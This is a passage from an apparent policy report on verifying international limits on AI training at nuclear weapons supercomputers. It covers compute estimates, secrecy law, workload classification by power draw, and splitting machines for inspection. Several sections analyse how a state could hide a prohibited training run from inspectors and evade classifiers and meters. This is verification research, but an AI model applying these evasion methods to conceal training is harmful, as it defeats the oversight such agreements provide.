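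Quite small computers could also reach the low thresholds. In 2025, Livermore bought a cluster called Matrix for AI and other work outside the classified network. According to LLNL, Matrix has 112 H100s. Those could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under nine months.

### Getting more from each operation

These times assume that the host trains a model from scratch with current methods. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that would take El Capitan 67 days to train now would take 22 days after one year, seven or eight days after two years, and two and a half days after three years. Livermore's system software lead told Auten and Epperly that the laboratory's choice of operating system would let it run El Capitan for at least ten years.

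Whether this makes cheating easier depends on how the parties set the limit. A limit fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would permit the smaller training run, so a host that waited would not violate the agreement. If the parties lowered the limit as algorithms improved, as the draft allows, a violation would take a smaller share of the machine's time after each reduction. Algorithmic progress could also slow, and a secret programme might not have the best methods, particularly if the agreement restricted research on them.

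The host could also start with a finished model and improve it through post-training, the further training, such as reinforcement learning, that follows a model's initial training on a large collection of text. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and gives OpenAI's emphasis on post-training as one reason. Scale alone also does not guarantee quality. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, even though xAI had trained it on more data. A state that already had a strong model might therefore improve it considerably with a few weeks on El Capitan.

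Development also takes experiments, which increase the computation required. Companies try many training methods on a smaller scale before a long run. Although GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. A weapons laboratory without a proven method would need more of its machine's time than the table suggests. But an agreement that limited only single runs would allow all of the laboratory's experiments if it kept each one below the threshold.

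### Where a state would cheat

El Capitan is much smaller than the largest commercial AI sites. The table uses the latest figures from Epoch AI for the two American sites and from Cottier and Bye for the Chinese one, and all rows use 40 per cent utilisation.

| Site | Operator or owner | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | 35 at peak | 43,400 | 16 hours | 67 days |
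| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | Up to 286 | 81,000 | 9 hours | 36 days |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 41 minutes | 2.9 days |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 29 minutes | 2 days |

Colossus 2 has 34 times El Capitan's capacity and could complete in eleven days the training that would take El Capitan a year. These are estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about four in five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in China, has a capacity of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Errors of that size hardly affect the comparison with Colossus 2, but they mean that Horinger could have anywhere from slightly less capacity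 than El Capitan to three times as much.

El Capitan started with about half the AI capacity of the leading commercial site and now has about 3 per cent. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI site in the world had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, three months before El Capitan took first place in the TOP500, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since.

Without an agreement, then, a government that wants a frontier model has little reason to train it on a weapons supercomputer, because it would do better to rent or requisition a commercial site. If an agreement put commercial sites under inspection, a state that meant to cheat would have to choose between a secret site and a weapons supercomputer that inspectors could not fully examine.

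A secret site could be small. At El Capitan's ratio of about 1,250 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a site would need between six and seven megawatts to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and less than a tenth of a megawatt to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which implies $250 million for the chips at the larger site and $2.5 million at the smaller.

Satellites would be unlikely to find a six-megawatt site or a room in an ordinary office building, because either would have very little cooling equipment to count. Cottier and Bye could estimate Horinger's capacity because it needs so much cooling. They counted the cooling towers and chillers, calculated how much heat these could remove, and found signs of operation in water vapour and the coloured traces of moving fans. They excluded one group of nearly identical buildings because it had too few cooling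 towers for powerful AI chips. Epoch AI says sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find.

Chips are easier to track than buildings because few companies make them. To locate chips already sold, Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain tracking with compulsory reporting, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. A state that diverted 8,000 new chips to a secret site would leave a gap in someone's records. It would also have to explain the site's electricity use and recruit staff who would keep the secret.

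A weapons supercomputer avoids these difficulties. Its owner bought the chips openly and has a legitimate reason for the power bill, and its staff already hold security clearances. Other governments expect it to be secret. If inspectors also could not examine its activity, a state could hide a training run there without building, buying or diverting anything.

A state would have reasons not to use El Capitan. Its location is well known, and a suspicious government would check it early. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would displace more than two months of the laboratories' simulations, and a state might prefer to buy 8,000 hidden chips, for less than half of El Capitan's $600 million price, if it thought it could get them unnoticed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would displace less than a day of weapons work, but it needs so few chips that a state might find them in an old university cluster. The risk from weapons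 supercomputers would be lowest in an agreement's early years, while unregistered chips were still easy to get, and highest once inspectors had tracked those chips down.

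## What a simulation run would reveal to a foreign inspector

The argument's second premise is that the host state cannot show the machine's ordinary work to foreigners. How far this is true depends on what the inspector would see. The input to a weapons simulation contains the design of a warhead. The electricity meter shows only how much power the machine draws, and El Capitan's peak power draw is already public. Other computer records, such as job names and run times, fall somewhere between the two, and their secrecy is harder to judge.

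### Restricted Data

The United States has had a separate category for nuclear secrets, called Restricted Data, since 1946. The Atomic Energy Act defines it as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only what the government has declassified. People in the field call this information "born classified" because a new calculation about a warhead is secret as soon as someone makes it, even if no official has looked at it.

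Unlike many other classified documents, those containing Restricted Data also don't become public automatically after a set time. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018) explains that they always need a review first, and that only the department's own reviewers can declassify them. Outside the armed forces, anyone who wants to see Secret or Top Secret Restricted Data needs a Q clearance, which requires a thorough background investigation. The department gives some companies permits to use Restricted Data, but under the Code of Federal Regulations these permits don't cover weapons design.

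The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* bars the exchange of Restricted Data with other nations, apart from a few exceptions in the sections around *Access to Restricted Data*. One exception lets the United States share weapons data with a nation that has already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. Britain has received such data under a 1958 agreement. In 1994 Congress added an exception for data needed for "the verification of a treaty". Under it, a president could in principle share some Restricted Data with a treaty partner after determining that doing so would promote the security interests of both nations and would not create an unreasonable risk. The exception mentions only cooperation with "another nation", so an international inspectorate might need a new law.

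It would be harder to admit a Chinese or Russian inspector. Since April 2025, the U.S. Code's *Safeguards and Security Matters* has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories. The Secretary of Energy can waive the ban, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days ahead that the visit serves American security and will reveal no classified data. The law exempts people who exchange information under treaties on nonproliferation, counterproliferation and counterterrorism, but an agreement on AI training might not count as any of these.

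Similarly, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, cannot inspect a weapons laboratory until the secretary certifies that they will see no Restricted Data. Congress could write an exception for an AI agreement, as it did for treaty verification, but all its recent rules on foreign visitors are based on the assumption that visitors must see nothing classified.

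Other nuclear-armed states also define their secrets by subject. France's heritage code permanently closes public archives that could help someone design, build, use or locate a nuclear weapon. Russia's 1993 law on state secrets lists the development, technology and production of nuclear munitions. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets covers national defence in general and has three grades of secrecy. These definitions clearly include warhead designs, but they do not settle whether a state would treat a supercomputer's power readings as secret.

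### From source code to power readings

The table divides what an inspector might see into eight layers. "Unclear" means the American definition does not settle the matter. That definition covers "all data concerning" weapons design, which could include a job's running time if that time revealed something about the design. Officials decide such cases using detailed classification guides, many of which are not public.

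| Layer | Status in the United States | What an expert might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of a weapons code | Secret | Which physical effects matter most in a weapon and how designers calculate them |
| Input geometry and materials | Secret | The design itself |
| Outputs | Secret | The expected explosive power and the conditions in which the weapon might fail |
| Memory contents during a weapons run | Secret | The design, and the state of the simulated explosion at that moment |
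| Job names and schedules | Broad purposes published; details unclear | Which warhead is getting attention and how fast the work is moving |
| Run lengths | Typical durations published; single jobs unclear | Roughly how detailed the simulation is |
| Number of chips | Published for the machine; unclear for single jobs | The largest simulation that would fit |
| Power traces | Peak published; detailed readings unclear | When jobs start and stop, and perhaps what kind of calculation they do |

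A simulation run's code, inputs, outputs and memory would all reveal information about the weapon's design. US codes include corrections based on the results of more than a thousand nuclear tests, and a state that has never tested a weapon could not easily work out those corrections. Memory is especially awkward for inspectors because the program loads the weapon's geometry and materials into it, so anyone who searched it during a run for an AI model's parameters would have access to the warhead design.

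Some programs on these machines are less sensitive. Los Alamos distributes MCNP, which tracks neutrons and other particles through matter, to approved users outside the laboratory, including reactor engineers and medical physicists. The input to such a program could still be secret.

Job names, times, chip counts and power readings would reveal more about the weapons programme than about the design of a weapon. If a log showed a few jobs a month for an old warhead and then several hundred in one week, a rival might conclude that designers had found a fault in the warhead. Over several years, the same log would show when simulations of a new warhead peaked and tapered off, which would indicate roughly how close it was to production. The host could replace each job name with a random number, but the log would still show when the jobs ran.

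Running times reveal less. Doubling a simulation's resolution takes about sixteen times as much computation, so an expert who saw a familiar job take sixteen times as long on the same chips could guess that its resolution had doubled. The number of chips limits the simulation's size. Each of El Capitan's chips has 128 gigabytes of memory, so a job on 1,000 chips has 128 terabytes. Assuming, for illustration, that each cell takes up a kilobyte, the simulation could have at most 128 billion cells. A rival could learn something about the laboratory's ambitions from that figure, but almost nothing about the shape of the warhead.

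### What the laboratories already publish

American laboratories already publish some of this information and apparently don't consider it dangerous. Chip counts, benchmark results, the typical length of a weapons simulation and El Capitan's part in the yearly assessment of the arsenal are public. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Purple supercomputer fades to black*, an article about the retirement of a machine installed in 2005, even gives the minimum speed the laboratory considered necessary for reliable three-dimensional weapons simulation, about 100 trillion operations a second.

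The laboratories publish more about unclassified work. *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* records that researchers announced record simulations on all 1,572,864 processor cores of Sequoia, another Livermore machine. They would be unlikely to announce the same detail about a warhead simulation, although an inspector would learn just as little from the core count.

The laboratories also publish small, unclassified stand-in programs that use a computer in much the same way as larger programs do. Livermore's LULESH simulates the shock wave from an explosion at a single point, a textbook problem with a known answer. It divides the material into an irregular mesh of cells that move with it, a method that many larger simulation codes also use. Chip makers can use LULESH to test new designs without seeing a weapons code. Livermore has published others, such as Kripke and Quicksilver,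 that imitate calculations of how particles travel through matter.

Inspectors could run proxy programs such as LULESH on their own computers to learn how a genuine simulation uses memory, chips and power. But the host wrote these programs, and foreign inspectors cannot compare them with the actual weapons codes. LULESH also models only one physical process, while a weapons code combines several. A genuine weapons job might therefore behave quite differently from LULESH, and an inspector could not tell whether the difference was innocent.

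### The destruction of Sierra

Livermore's disposal of its Sierra supercomputer shows how cautious it is about hardware that has run a weapons code. Sierra had 240 racks of processors and ran classified simulations for about seven years before the lab shut it down in October 2025. Staff removed its lithium-ion batteries by hand, had the circuit boards and processors shredded, and turned the flash memory to powder, according to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*, which draws on reporting by Wired.

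Laboratories shred hardware outside nuclear work too. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) describes a machine that shreds a hard drive every ten seconds. The drives held no classified data, but the laboratory destroyed them because the data belonged to its users. Sierra's processors are better evidence of Livermore's caution. A processor retains little or nothing once the power is off, so shredding them protected against a small risk. Livermore also lost little by doing so, since the machine was obsolete.

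A nuclear weapons laboratory would be unlikely to let inspectors take away a chip for examination. It might refuse to return a measuring device that they had installed next to the machine, and it might also object to a device that transmitted its readings. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that classified weapons systems run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any outside network. A transmitter would create the kind of connection that the air gap is meant to prevent.

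Destroying a machine also destroys evidence of what it computed, so inspectors who wanted to examine the hardware would have to do so before the host retired it. They would also need to witness the shredding or check serial numbers, because otherwise the host could report chips as destroyed and move them to a secret site.

### Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under Article I of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon states promise "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. If an American official showed warhead geometry to a German or Brazilian inspector, the United States could be in breach, even if the inspector was there to look for AI training. The inspector's government could also be in breach of Article II, which forbids it to seek or receive help in making nuclear weapons.

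Article I concerns help with weapons, and knowing how many chips a job used would not help anyone build a bomb. The article is therefore an obstacle to showing foreigners the code, inputs, outputs and memory, but probably not the running times or power readings.

Drawing inspectors only from nuclear-armed states would not fully avoid the problem. The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1967, and only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China did. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, but showing a weapon design to an inspector from one of them would raise the same difficulty under Article I.

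Limiting the inspectors to nationals of the five nuclear-weapon states would remove most of the difficulty with Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. National secrecy laws would still apply, and these states have the specialists best able to exploit what they saw. A Chinese weapons designer might learn how to make a lighter warhead, or which kind of interceptor would disable an American warhead. The United States could most easily admit a British inspector, since Britain already receives American weapons data, but that would do little to reassure China. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to rely on the five to police one another.

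International inspectorates usually recruit more widely. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 international civil servants to enforce its convention, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament. An AI inspectorate that recruited this way would have to keep many of its staff out of the weapons laboratories, or use procedures that prevented any of them from seeing a weapon design.

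### Why reassurance also exposes

Even if the law allowed inspection, a host might refuse it for strategic reasons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that access which reassures a rival also exposes things the rival could use in a war or an arms race. Their model has two states, one that could secretly arm and another that monitors it. If spies and satellites are not enough, the first state must open itself to inspection. Its openness determines τ, the probability that the second state detects cheating.

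An agreement then has to meet two conditions. The probability τ must be high enough to make cheating a bad bet for the first state. But the access needed to achieve it must not give the second state such a large military advantage that it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the agreement. An agreement based on inspection is possible only if:

lowest τ that deters cheating ≤ highest τ that is safe for the host

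The lowest acceptable τ rises if cheating would succeed quickly or bring a large advantage. If the forbidden activity resembles a permitted one, inspectors need more intrusive access to reach any given τ. The highest safe τ falls if the host keeps other secrets in the same place. Coe and Vaynman call these "colocated" secrets.

The history of arms control gives their theory some support. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count. They did not agree to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

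Weapons supercomputers are a difficult case in this theory because the forbidden training would run on the same chips as permitted simulation, and the host's other secrets are in the same building, often in the same memory. The model also has only two states, so it cannot represent the host's worry that a weapon design might leak from an inspector to a third country.

Agreement is still possible under this theory. Coe and Vaynman find that detection need not be certain, because both sides would lose the benefits of a deal if it collapsed. They also find that a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing of military value. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing states' secrets.

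Vaynman warns in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that new technology does not always make arms control easier, because it can improve espionage as well as monitoring. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare AI training runs above a set size. He proposes that its monitoring should have a property he calls filterability, which means that the evidence of compliance must be separable from the secrets around it, and the host must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

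An inspector's promise to forget what they saw would not meet this requirement. If a job log contains names, times, chip counts and a label for the type of work, an inspector who reads the whole log has still seen the names. If the host could give the inspector only the times and chip counts, in a form the inspector could trust, the inspector would not see the names at all.

Daley also wants independent tests of how much repeated or combined answers reveal. A single monthly total of chip-hours may be harmless, but hourly totals over several years would amount to a schedule of the weapons programme. A rival could combine them with satellite images or hiring records, and could store the data until better AI systems could analyse it. A host deciding whether to release a power trace therefore has to consider what a rival might infer from it many years later.

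If the host responds by releasing less, the other side has more reason to doubt its compliance. Political opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the host more worried about spying. Daley thinks filterability could slow this cycle but not end it, since some information will always leak. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture whether monitoring large AI computers could do the same against a hostile state.

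### Closed and negotiable layers

Only some of the records from a weapons simulation would reveal the weapon's design. The source code, inputs, outputs and memory of a running job are firmly closed to foreign inspectors. The treaty exception in American law might allow a president to share some of this material, but no president is likely to give a rival a warhead design in return for better evidence about AI training.

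The number of chips in an American machine and its peak power are already public, so the host would only have to let inspectors check them. The host might agree to disclose running times, chip-hours and less detailed power readings, at least if it could group several jobs together or delay the reports. It probably would not disclose job names, but inspectors could do without them.

An inspecting party could accept vaguer reports if the training threshold were higher. If the reports left 1 per cent of El Capitan's year unexplained, that time would be enough for five training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a twentieth of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Delaying the reports by six months would help to hide the pace of a warhead programme, but it would also give a state time to finish a forbidden model and copy it elsewhere.

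Even a precise record would be only the host's claim. An entry with a random number, 4,000 chips and nine days could describe a warhead simulation or, at 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just above the draft treaty's limit. To tell which, inspectors would need evidence of what the chips were doing.

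## Telling training from simulation by power, network and chip measurements

Inspectors who cannot look at a program might still identify what kind it is from the power it draws, the data it moves between chips and the circuits it uses. This is called workload classification. The argument's third premise is that inspectors cannot determine from such measurements what the machine is running.

### How the two kinds of program differ

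A training run repeats one step many thousands of times. The chips all calculate at once, pause to combine their results and start again, so the power draw tends to rise and dip in a regular pattern that can last for weeks. A simulation also advances step by step, but each step involves several kinds of calculation and the work changes as the simulated explosion develops, so the power draw should be less regular.

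Training and simulation also use the network differently. In training, the chips combine the adjustments each has calculated, which sends large bursts of data across the whole machine. In a simulation, each chip typically handles one region of the weapon and mostly exchanges boundary values with chips handling neighbouring regions.

Third, training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, while weapons simulation mostly uses 64-bit ones. A power meter doesn't record this, but many chips have counters that log the number of operations of each type without keeping the numbers themselves. An inspector would have to trust that the host had not tampered with the chip or the software that reads the counter.

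*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with what the host declared. This would be strong evidence in an ordinary AI data centre, but at a weapons laboratory the intercepted data would include the density and temperature of parts of a warhead. The host could therefore at most let a tap record the amount and timing of the traffic.

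### Experiments with power meters

Most experiments have used power, because it is the easiest thing to measure without touching the computer. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) attached one sensor to a rack of 36 nodes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a civilian laboratory. They wanted to detect misuse of scientific computers, such as cryptocurrency mining. They ran 12 benchmark programs 50 times each and recorded the current 120 times a second. They then cut the recordings into two-second windows and trained a classifier to identify the program from statistics about each group of four windows.

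In the headline results, the classifier was right up to 97 per cent of the time when it named a program and found up to 95 per cent of that program's samples, but results for individual programs varied much more. It recognised three programs perfectly, but found only 3 per cent of the samples of a fourth, which it confused with other programs. When it named a fifth, it was right 17 per cent of the time. Programs with a steady power draw were especially hard to recognise. Copos and Peisert left out two of the 12 programs because they finished too quickly. One of these was SNAP, which simulates the movement of neutral particles and is probably the closest of the 12 to nuclear weapons work.

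Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues tested the same idea on a single two-processor server in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*. They ran programs from one of the same benchmark suites one at a time, for about five minutes each. On a score that combines false alarms and misses, their classifier reached 98 per cent for versions of the programs that share one memory, but 85 per cent for versions that pass messages between processes, as supercomputer programs do. Neither experiment used GPUs or included AI training.

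In a much larger study of real jobs, *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) analysed a year of records from Summit, a civilian supercomputer at Oak Ridge built from the same types of chip as Sierra. The jobs had no labels describing their power use, so software grouped them by the shape of their power curves. About 60,000 of the roughly 200,000 jobs fell into 119 usable groups, and the remaining groups were too small or too mixed. A classifier then assigned unseen jobs to the right group 86 per cent of the time.

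That figure came from jobs run in the same year as the training examples. When Karimi and colleagues trained the classifier on earlier months and tested it on the next three, its accuracy on known groups fell to between 49 and 66 per cent, because the mix of work on a supercomputer keeps changing. The groups are also based on power curves rather than programs. Most machine-learning jobs fell into the same broad category, heavy computation at high power, as most aerodynamics jobs. Finer groups within that category might separate the two, but the study did not test this.

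More recently, *Minos* (2026) measured how often, and by how much, individual GPUs' power spikes above their rated limit, and grouped programs with similar patterns. The groups are meant for managing power, so they could reasonably put a simulation and a training run together if both loaded the chip in the same way, whereas an inspector would need to tell the two apart.

All these experiments assumed an operator with nothing to hide. Copos and Peisert exclude users who try to avoid detection, and the later studies were about energy and scheduling, where evasion is rarely an issue. An inspecting party has to assume that the operator is a government with skilled staff and a reason to deceive. Scher and Thiergart think such a state could easily defeat many classification methods, because it could accept somewhat slower training in order to disguise it.

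### The missing examples of weapons codes

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and Copos and Peisert note that theirs can identify only programs it was trained on. Foreign inspectors will have no recordings that they know came from weapons codes. If the host supplied recordings labelled "weapons simulation", inspectors could not tell whether a training run was among them.

*Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (Ryujin, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) measured three of Livermore's large simulation codes on Sierra, a machine built for weapons work. One of them, Ares, models the flow of materials, radiation and high explosives together. The report describes uses such as fusion experiments and does not call any of the three a weapons code, but their physics is similar, and they are closer to weapons codes than Livermore's small stand-in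 programs are.

The codes drew between 768 and 1,012 watts per node in the main tests. The processors in each node had a combined rating of about 1,580 watts, so the simulations left much of the available power unused. But when Ryujin and colleagues ran one Ares problem on 80 nodes instead of five, the average fell from 967 to 768 watts per node, and changes to the code also affected power draw. An inspector who knew how much power Ares drew on five nodes might therefore not recognise the program on 80, or after an update. The published figures are also averages over whole jobs, so they don't show how power draw rose and fell during a run.

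Inspectors could instead check only whether a job looks like AI training. They can record as many training runs as they like for comparison, and the United States could let them do so on Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified companion, which has the same chips. This would work reasonably well against a host that trained in the usual way, but it would not help much against one that had changed its methods, because the inspectors would again have no examples of its training.

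Treating every unfamiliar job as suspicious would not work either, because most legitimate jobs on a weapons supercomputer would be unfamiliar. The classifier that Karimi and colleagues built can label a job as belonging to no known group, and it did so correctly for 82 to 91 per cent of unfamiliar jobs, but that label would not separate training from legitimate work.

### Small errors and small violations

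Suppose that inspectors had a classifier better than any of these, which recognised all training and wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of simulation time. Suppose also that El Capitan ran simulations all year, except during one prohibited training run at 40 per cent utilisation.

| What happened during the year | Time spent training | Share of the year | Total time flagged as training |
|---|---|---|---|
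| No violation | None | 0% | 11 days |
| One run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 hours | 0.2% | 11.6 days |
| One run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.7 days | 2% | 17.5 days |
| One run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 67 days | 18% | 76 days |

The largest violation would be obvious. The smallest would add about half a day of alarms to the year's 11 days of false alarms, and inspectors could find it only by investigating every alarm, which would mean asking for the details of weapons jobs. The run of 10²⁵ FLOP would stand out if the error rate stayed at exactly 3 per cent. But if changes to the laboratories' codes raised it to 5 per cent, a year with no violation would produce 18 days of false alarms, slightly more than the total number of alarm days in a year with the run at 3 per cent. The results from Summit suggest that changes in the error rate of this size are likely.

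The example also favors the inspectors by treating a classifier's errors as evenly spread over all jobs, which they are not. If a particular way of training looks like simulation, the classifier may miss the entire run, even if its average error rate in tests was low.

Permitted AI work makes low thresholds even harder to verify. If fine-tuning and training small models took up 5 per cent of El Capitan's year, a perfect classifier would report 18 days of training, and inspectors would still have to determine whether those days were spent on many small runs or one prohibited run. At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP they would not need to, because 18 days is too short to reach the threshold at any utilisation the host is likely to achieve.

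The draft agreement does not address this mix of workloads. Scher and colleagues describe monitoring that begins by determining whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Chips on a weapons supercomputer may be doing either of these or simulating a warhead.

### Limiting the network

Since telling training from simulation is so uncertain, inspectors might prefer to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. Slow links can carry the short text of users' questions and a finished model's answers, but the adjustments that chips exchange during training are far larger, so the pods could not efficiently train one model together. Inspectors could check the arrangement by examining the cables and network equipment and installing cameras, without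 seeing any code.

Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods available with existing technology. But they warn that it could obstruct permitted uses such as generating video, and that new training methods might get around it.

This would hinder weapons simulation much more. A large simulation spreads its cells over thousands of chips, and each chip needs new boundary values from its neighbours at every time step before it can continue. A pod of 128 El Capitan chips has about 16 terabytes of memory, less than a three-hundredth of the machine's total. The laboratories could still run small simulations inside a pod, but they bought El Capitan to run simulations too large for one.

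Pods would not enforce the strictest threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, either. At 40 per cent utilisation, a pod of 128 El Capitan chips would reach it in about 230 days without any connection to the rest of the machine, and El Capitan could be divided into more than 340 such pods. An agreement with that limit would have to restrict how long each pod could train as well as how fast it could communicate. A single pod would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than sixty to reach 10²⁶.

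### Limiting the arithmetic

Another possibility is to disable the low-precision circuits that make AI training fast. El Capitan would keep its 64-bit speed but lose the sixteenfold advantage at 16 bits. With only 64-bit arithmetic, it would need one and a half to three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on which circuits the training used. It would still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five to eleven days.

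The restriction would slow the laboratories' permitted AI work by roughly the same factor. An assistant for weapons designers that now takes ten seconds to answer might take a minute or two.

An agreement that disabled the low-precision circuits designed for AI could also slow down simulations on newer machines. NVIDIA gives the ordinary 64-bit speed of the Rubin chip, which Los Alamos will use in Mission, as about 33 trillion operations a second, roughly half that of an El Capitan chip. For multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), the company claims up to 200 trillion through emulation. Software splits each 64-bit number into several shorter ones, multiplies them on the low-precision circuits, and adds up the results. Without those circuits, simulations that relied on emulation would lose most of that speed.

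Emulation helps programs that spend their time multiplying matrices, but many physics simulations spend much of their time on other calculations. Los Alamos might therefore run most of its codes on the ordinary 64-bit circuits and lose little performance. But if even some weapons codes used emulation, counters that logged low-precision arithmetic would no longer distinguish training from simulation, because both would use the same circuits. The clearest of the three differences would then be less useful on the next generation of weapons supercomputers as they came into service.

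### What a meter can bound

Measurements taken from outside a site are better for setting an upper limit on how much computing it does than for identifying which programs it runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests converting a site's total energy use into an approximate FLOP count, but cautions that this may reveal only large violations.

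Figures for El Capitan support that caution. Running at its peak of 34.8 megawatts for a year, the machine would use about 305 gigawatt-hours. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 56 gigawatt-hours at 40 per cent utilisation and 16 bits, or about 22 if the host trained more efficiently at 8 bits. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, would take about half a gigawatt-hour. Ryujin and colleagues describe rack meters at Sandia that are accurate to within 1 per cent, good enough for billing. An error of 1 per cent in El Capitan's annual total would be about 3 gigawatt-hours, enough energy for five runs at the treaty limit.

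Even a perfect power meter would show only that the machine had been busy, and a weapons supercomputer nearly always is. The measurement is more informative if inspectors can account for some of the computing in another way. Baker and colleagues would use power sensors to estimate all the computing done at a site, and the jobs that inspectors had checked by other means would have to add up to that total. They list predicting a job's power use as an unsolved research problem, and expect that states could get round such sensors until there is substantial progress. Inspectors also could not re-run a weapons job to check it, so much of the total at a weapons laboratory would remain unexplained.

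The number of hours a machine spends at full load might set a tighter limit on training. Zhao, Rrapaj and colleagues found that the machines at a civilian computing centre in Berkeley drew much less power on average than at their peak, and Livermore's codes on Sierra also drew much less than the processors' rated maximum. Efficient training keeps the chips busier and would probably draw more. If El Capitan spent only 300 hours of a year near full load, it could have trained at full speed for at most 300 hours, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a fifth of the California threshold of 10²⁶, so inspectors could exclude a full-speed run of that size. A slower run would draw less power but last longer, so to exclude one, inspectors would also need to know what the machine was doing during its hours at moderate load.

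Hourly readings would be enough for this kind of limit. Copos and Peisert thought that recording more than 120 times a second would improve classification, but a host has good reason to refuse because researchers have used fine power measurements to extract secret keys from encryption devices. Hourly readings would reveal much less, and could still confirm that a machine was switched off when the host said it was, or that it had not done enough computing for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be harder to rule out because it could fit into a single busy day.

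## Dividing a supercomputer into inspected and uninspected parts

If inspectors cannot reliably tell what a chip is doing, they could try to limit how many chips work unobserved. The host would open most of the machine to them and run its weapons codes on an uninspected part too small for a prohibited training run. Inspectors would have to confirm the size of that part, but they would not need to know what it computed. American weapons laboratories have divided their computers for decades to keep secret data off open networks, and their experience provides some basis for judging the idea.

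### Four kinds of division

The cheapest way to divide a supercomputer is in software. Every supercomputer has a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to nodes, and staff can configure it to reserve certain nodes for weapons work. They can also set the network to block traffic between those nodes and the rest. An inspector could check these settings during a visit, but staff could change them minutes after the inspector left. Between visits, the only evidence would be logs written by the host's own software.

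Dividing the machine by its cabling is easier to check than dividing it by software. Once staff unplug the cables that connect the two parts, inspectors can see that the parts are disconnected, count the chips on each side and seal the empty sockets without reading any code. Anyone who reconnected the parts would have to break the seals. The uninspected part could still train a model by itself if it had enough chips, so its size matters as much as the disconnection.

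In a division by time, the whole machine runs weapons codes for an agreed number of hours and is open to inspection for the rest. Hourly power readings could show that staff had switched it off between closed and open periods. Inspectors would know nothing about the closed hours except how many there were. El Capitan is so fast that it would have to be closed for less than 16 hours a year at a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, or less than 67 days a year at 10²⁶ FLOP.

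Separate machines are the easiest arrangement to verify. Inspectors could count the chips in the uninspected machine during installation, before it held any secrets, and later check that no cable connected it to a larger machine. This arrangement is also the most expensive, because an idle machine cannot run the other's jobs.

In the mid-1990s Sandia used two of these methods at once. It had separate Cray computers and storage systems for classified and unclassified work, but moved its largest machine, an Intel Paragon with 3,744 processors, between the two on a schedule (Cahoon, Noe and Vandevender, *High Performance Computing at Sandia National Labs*, 1995).

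### ASCI Red and Red Storm

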